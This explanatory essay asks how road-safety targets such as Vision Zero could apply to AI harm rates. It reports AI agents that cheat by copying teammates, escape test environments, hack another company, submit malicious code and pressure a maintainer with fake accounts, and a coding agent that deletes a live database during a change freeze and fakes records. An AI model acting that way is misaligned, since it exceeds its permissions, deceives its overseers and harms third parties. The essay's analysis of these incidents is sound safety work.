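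Even a reliable rate for one agent may not hold for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The rate was 94 percent if the teammate's work had been accepted, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Multiplying a single agent's rate by the number of agents could therefore greatly underestimate the total, so a company that uses teams of agents needs to test them as teams.

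### The tolerances that companies' decisions reveal

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents from both companies also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

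After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, because isolated test environments had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused after a single breach, so its tolerance for agents attacking another company seems to have been close to zero. But it has since released new models, so it accepted some chance of another breach, though it has not put a number on that chance.

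On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model was less inclined to give up on a task, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent keep working after a program crashes, but it is dangerous when the agent tries to get around a rule.

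OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month although the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved. The company therefore has a limit on misbehaviour that is separate from its capability thresholds, and it was willing to lose sales to enforce it. GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was presumably within this limit in November. Outsiders can infer that the limit lies between the behaviour of GPT-6.1 and that of GPT-6.2, but they can't tell exactly where, or whether OpenAI moved it in the meantime.

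Google's release of Gemini 3.8 Flash does not show that the company considers a cheating rate of 62.8 percent acceptable. Gray Swan published its results only in December 2026, and Google may not have measured the same behaviour before the release. Chauncey Starr made a similar error in reasoning when he assumed that existing death rates showed what people accept. If Google leaves the model unchanged now that the figure is public, that would be better evidence of what it tolerates.

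*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Shared limits would give all developers the same baseline, so they could no longer justify weaker safeguards by pointing at one another. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not proposed an exact threshold or explained what a developer would have to do to pass.

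## Which road-safety methods carry over to AI systems

Six features of road traffic made it practical for Sweden to pursue zero deaths. Officials could count the deaths. Engineers knew that crash energy was what killed people. Everybody knew who built the roads and the cars, and both changed slowly, so lessons from old crashes still applied to new roads. Investigators studied fatal crashes in depth, although they worked for the road authority. And a median barrier protects a driver who is drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Driverless taxis share most of these features, but chatbots and AI agents share far fewer:

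| Condition | Driverless taxis | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm that people can count | Yes | Bad answers, but rarely injuries | Forbidden actions, but not all the damage |
| A known physical cause | Yes | No | Partly, since damage requires access |
| Designers who are easy to identify | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Slow-changing technology | No | No | No |
| Independent investigation | Partly | Very little | Very little |
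| Measures that work whatever users do | Yes | Few | Some |

Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports are enough to calculate a harm rate for its taxis. Chatbot companies can count bad answers, but they rarely learn whether those answers harmed anyone. AI agents usually leave a log of the commands they run, so a company can count how often an agent deletes a file without permission. The resulting damage is harder to add up, especially when another company suffers it.

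An AI system's words have no equivalent of the 30 km/h limit that protects pedestrians, because advice to halve a dose may be right for one patient and fatal for another. Agents are closer to cars, because an agent can do only the damage that its access allows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, then faked about 4,000 records. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, so limiting access is the nearest equivalent to a speed limit.

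All three technologies change quickly. Robotaxis get frequent software updates, though the streets they drive on stay the same. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's safety record comes from a much less capable product.

The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated fatal crashes involving automated vehicles and published its findings. When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, the facts mostly emerge through lawsuits and journalism. Outsiders have difficulty investigating AI agents because the companies hold the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems, while public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered.

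Unlike a robotaxi passenger, who cannot make the car speed, a chatbot user can rephrase a request until the safeguards fail. Limits on what an agent can access work whatever its user asks for, but they also need testing, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

### Problems that roads do not have

Most drivers who break the rules are not trying to hurt anyone. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 incidents, identifies six ways AI causes harm, three of them intentional: people build harmful systems, misuse ordinary ones or attack them. For example, Google's image search was working as designed when it showed ovens to people looking for a "Jewish baby stroller", because antisemitic groups had labelled pictures of portable ovens with that phrase. Unlike road hazards such as icy bends, attackers look for a way around each new safeguard.

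Attacks also lack a usable denominator for calculating harm rates. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether several AI harms were becoming more or less common relative to use. They could not do so for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attempts go unreported.

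Another difference is that one update can change a product everywhere at once, as it can with Waymo's fleet. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one each year. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, there will be 1,000 failures in about one year out of a hundred and none in the other years. The average is ten a year in both cases, so a limit on the average would not distinguish between them.

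A road has a fixed purpose, while people use the same chatbot to ask about recipes, contracts and chest pain. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". Physical machines are limited by their materials, but developers can keep adding functions to software until nobody understands what it should and should not do. Dobbe suggests using simpler, specialised systems for many safety-critical tasks. His argument is convincing against certifying a model as safe for every use, but weaker against testing a general model for one defined task, such as answering questions about prescriptions.

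People also disagree about what counts as harm. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with damage to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how AI safety has expanded to include systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress overall. The broader scope makes it harder to set a numerical limit, because a count of harms is less reliable when assessors disagree about what to include. Two doctors will usually agree that a leg is broken, but they may disagree about whether a lonely teenager's friendship with a chatbot is harmful.

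### Safety as a property of the whole system

The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations work together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI, beginning with her lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get updates and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a highly accurate face-recognition system can be dangerous when a government uses it to persecute people.

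The 2018 Uber crash, in which a test car killed a pedestrian, illustrates Leveson's approach. The car's operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB identified her behaviour as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert. People who watch a machine that nearly always works will get distracted, so a replacement operator would have had the same problem.

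Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts identify the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions, and turn each into a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match the abilities and autonomy of the deployed model. Analysts then look for ways a control could fail because someone omits it, applies it wrongly, mistimes it or stops it too soon.

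A controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and an accurate picture of what it controls. A chatbot talking to someone in crisis can have a clear goal and offer a hotline number, but it gets no feedback on whether the person calls. A follow-up message or a direct transfer to a counsellor might fix that, but a more accurate model would not.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. Its title refers to Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and to AUC, a measure of a model's accuracy. One example is a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, and it would have been unfair even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

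Cheating rates varied widely between models in Gray Swan's tests, so the model still matters a great deal. Leveson is also wary of relying on probabilities, because a low probability does not rule out an accident. But language models cannot satisfy a constraint every time, and a company needs to count its model's failures to know how often they happen.

### Who the system designers are

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Hoffmann explains that if OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Under EU law, the developer is the "provider", and someone who uses AI privately does not count as a deployer.

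Auckland Transport's *Vision Zero for the greater good* adopts the Swedish principle that designers must do more when users fail, which could also apply to AI. *Vision Zero for system designers*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), defines a designer as anyone whose work influences road safety, but such a broad definition helped defeat Sweden's attempt to create a general legal duty for designers.

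For AI, dividing responsibility according to what each party can change makes more sense. The developer can retrain the model and warn customers about known faults. The deployer chooses the task, what the system can access and when a person takes over. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's answers against its real policy or sent refund questions to staff. But if chatbots at 50 companies invented policies because of the same flaw in one model, only the developer could fix the flaw in the model itself.

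Users should follow the rules, but they cannot be expected to find hidden faults. Dobbe argues that developers and deployers are responsible for preventing foreseeable malfunctions. When a user deliberately misuses a system, the user is to blame, but the developer still has to try to prevent it from happening again.

Responsibility can end up with whoever is nearest to the accident. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call this person a "liability sink". A doctor may get the blame for following an AI system's bad recommendation or ignoring a good one, despite having no say in its design. They also discuss the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can tell who is responsible. They propose using diagrams to record, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for each decision.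 They developed these for systems such as autonomous vehicles, and a deployer would need more information from its suppliers to draw one for a chatbot. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, describe the opacity of AI supply chains as a structural barrier to safety.

### The growth problem

Because a constant harm rate means more harm as use grows, a company that wants to keep the number of harmful events below a fixed maximum must lower the rate as exposure rises:

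permitted rate = maximum number of events ÷ exposure

If use triples, the permitted rate falls by two thirds.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that responses encouraging self-harm or suicide, or failing to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60 to 33 percent of these conversations. These totals are probably much too high, because they are based on failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. The trend is more believable, since a similar error in both years would largely cancel out. Even so, under their model, there was only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while chatbots became safer per conversation.

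Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance, looked for an AI equivalent of deaths per mile. Their index of incidents grew 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, but their index of usage grew 19-fold, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80 percent. The incident index includes copyright lawsuits and banned accounts, so it is a poor measure of injury. They acknowledge that the index cannot give an absolute rate.

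Whether a growing total of harmful events matters depends on what the new use replaces. Robotaxi trips often replace more dangerous human driving, so it is reasonable to limit their harm rate relative to that of human drivers. Conversations with an AI companion may not replace anything dangerous, so the case for limiting the total number of harmful events is stronger.

### Four policies and how they go wrong

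A fixed limit on the harm rate is easy to understand and check. Its main flaw is that it allows too much harm as use grows or better safeguards become available. Companies can also lower their measured rate by choosing a convenient denominator. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical answers, counting millions of homework conversations lowers its overall rate without protecting any patient.

Comparing a system with human performance works well for driverless taxis, although it can miss errors that people seldom make, such as driving into a closed freeway lane. The comparison is much harder to apply to an AI companion that is available all night, since no human does that job. The resulting benchmark may be too lenient if the people used for comparison are careless, or too strict if the user would otherwise get no help.

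A zero-harm target with interim targets keeps pressure on companies to improve. However, a company may miss its targets without consequence or meet them by detecting fewer failures, as some employers do with injuries. A chatbot could also reach zero dangerous medical answers by refusing every medical question. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, wants the path to zero to be "measurable, owned, and reviewable", so that someone has to answer for a missed target. For AI, outsiders would also need to check how the company counts failures.

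A ban on defined harms is best when the activity has little value. For example, society loses almost nothing by banning apps that create fake sexual images of real people without their consent. A ban on a bad outcome, such as any dangerous medical answer, would make every chatbot that discusses medicine illegal, because none is perfect. It could also push people towards a worse alternative, as the Delaney Clause did. If a ban is narrow, however, developers may find a harmful variation that it does not cover.

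### A worked example

A hypothetical chatbot answers questions about prescription drugs. It has 10 million conversations in its first year, and use doubles every year. The company defines its harm class as answers that at least two of three independent pharmacists judge could kill or seriously injure a user who followed them. One conversation in 10,000 contains such an answer.

The company sets a ceiling of 1,000 dangerous answers a year, however much use grows. Its long-term goal is zero, and its interim target is to reduce the number by 20 percent each year:

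| Year | Conversations | Dangerous answers at a constant rate | Interim target | Rate needed | Expected in a sample of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1,000 | Starting point: 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 million | 2,000 | 800 | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 million | 4,000 | 640 | 1 in 62,500 | 16 |
| 4 | 80 million | 8,000 | 512 | 1 in 156,250 | 6 |

Pharmacists cannot read every conversation. Software therefore screens a random sample of a million each year, and the pharmacists check whatever it flags. If they find *a* dangerous answers one year and expect *b* the next, they have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement when

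*a* − *b* > 2.8 × √(*a* + *b*)

If the company expects 100 dangerous answers in its first sample, the expected number has to fall to about 64, or by 36 percent, before it can reliably detect an improvement. The interim targets require the rate to fall by 60 percent a year, which the company can detect in years two and three. The expected fall from 16 to 6 in year four is too small to detect without samples of about two million in years three and four. The company also has to test the screening software, because if the software misses a fifth of dangerous answers, the true number is 25 percent higher than the estimate.

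A yearly check is too slow to catch a bad update, so the company first gives each update to a tenth of its users and checks 50,000 of their conversations, which takes about nine days in year two. At that year's target rate, it should find about two dangerous answers. If it finds seven or more, it must pause the update and restore the previous version. An update that met the target would trigger a pause by chance about one time in 220. An update that made dangerous answers five times as common would trigger one 87 percent of the time.

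If investigators can reproduce a chatbot answer that led to a death, the company should stop the chatbot from answering that question until it has fixed the fault, because anyone else who asks might be in danger. It should do this even though a single death would not show that the rate of harm had risen. The company should also publish how many questions the chatbot refuses, so that nobody mistakes more refusals for better advice.

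The calculation cannot justify the ceiling of 1,000. A regulator might think the public should bear no more than 100, or accept more if users would otherwise get worse advice. The ceiling also does not account for who is at risk. People with epilepsy could receive most of the dangerous answers, so the company would need a separate limit on the rate for each major group of drugs.

### What incident databases contain and miss

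The imaginary company can sample its own conversations, but outsiders must rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, whose volunteers submit mainly news articles for editors to review, had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues used it. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts news automatically and had 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 hazards that could have led to harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third. Merging duplicates and removing OECD reports without actual harm left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

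Counting entries in incident databases can be very misleading. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, they counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis. In the OECD monitor, the researchers found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate incidents remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

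An incident reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI, records it and tells someone who publishes it. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be included. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, and none of its cases includes a child's own account. It warns that slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

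Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of these incidents. Their filings, which had to cover risks that matter to investors, mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to independent news media.

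New laws will fill only some of the gaps. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) puts the deadline at 2 to 15 days. But these reports go to authorities, which do not have to publish them. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers. They apply only to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they would not normally cover one patient's death from a chatbot's dosing error.

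Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their data on AI incidents, and that NIST collect anonymous reports as NASA does for aviation. Anaesthesia provides a good precedent, because researchers there used malpractice claims to develop safer practices. But neither claims nor incident reports show how much people use a product for a particular task. Companies would also have to publish that usage data before anyone could calculate a harm rate.
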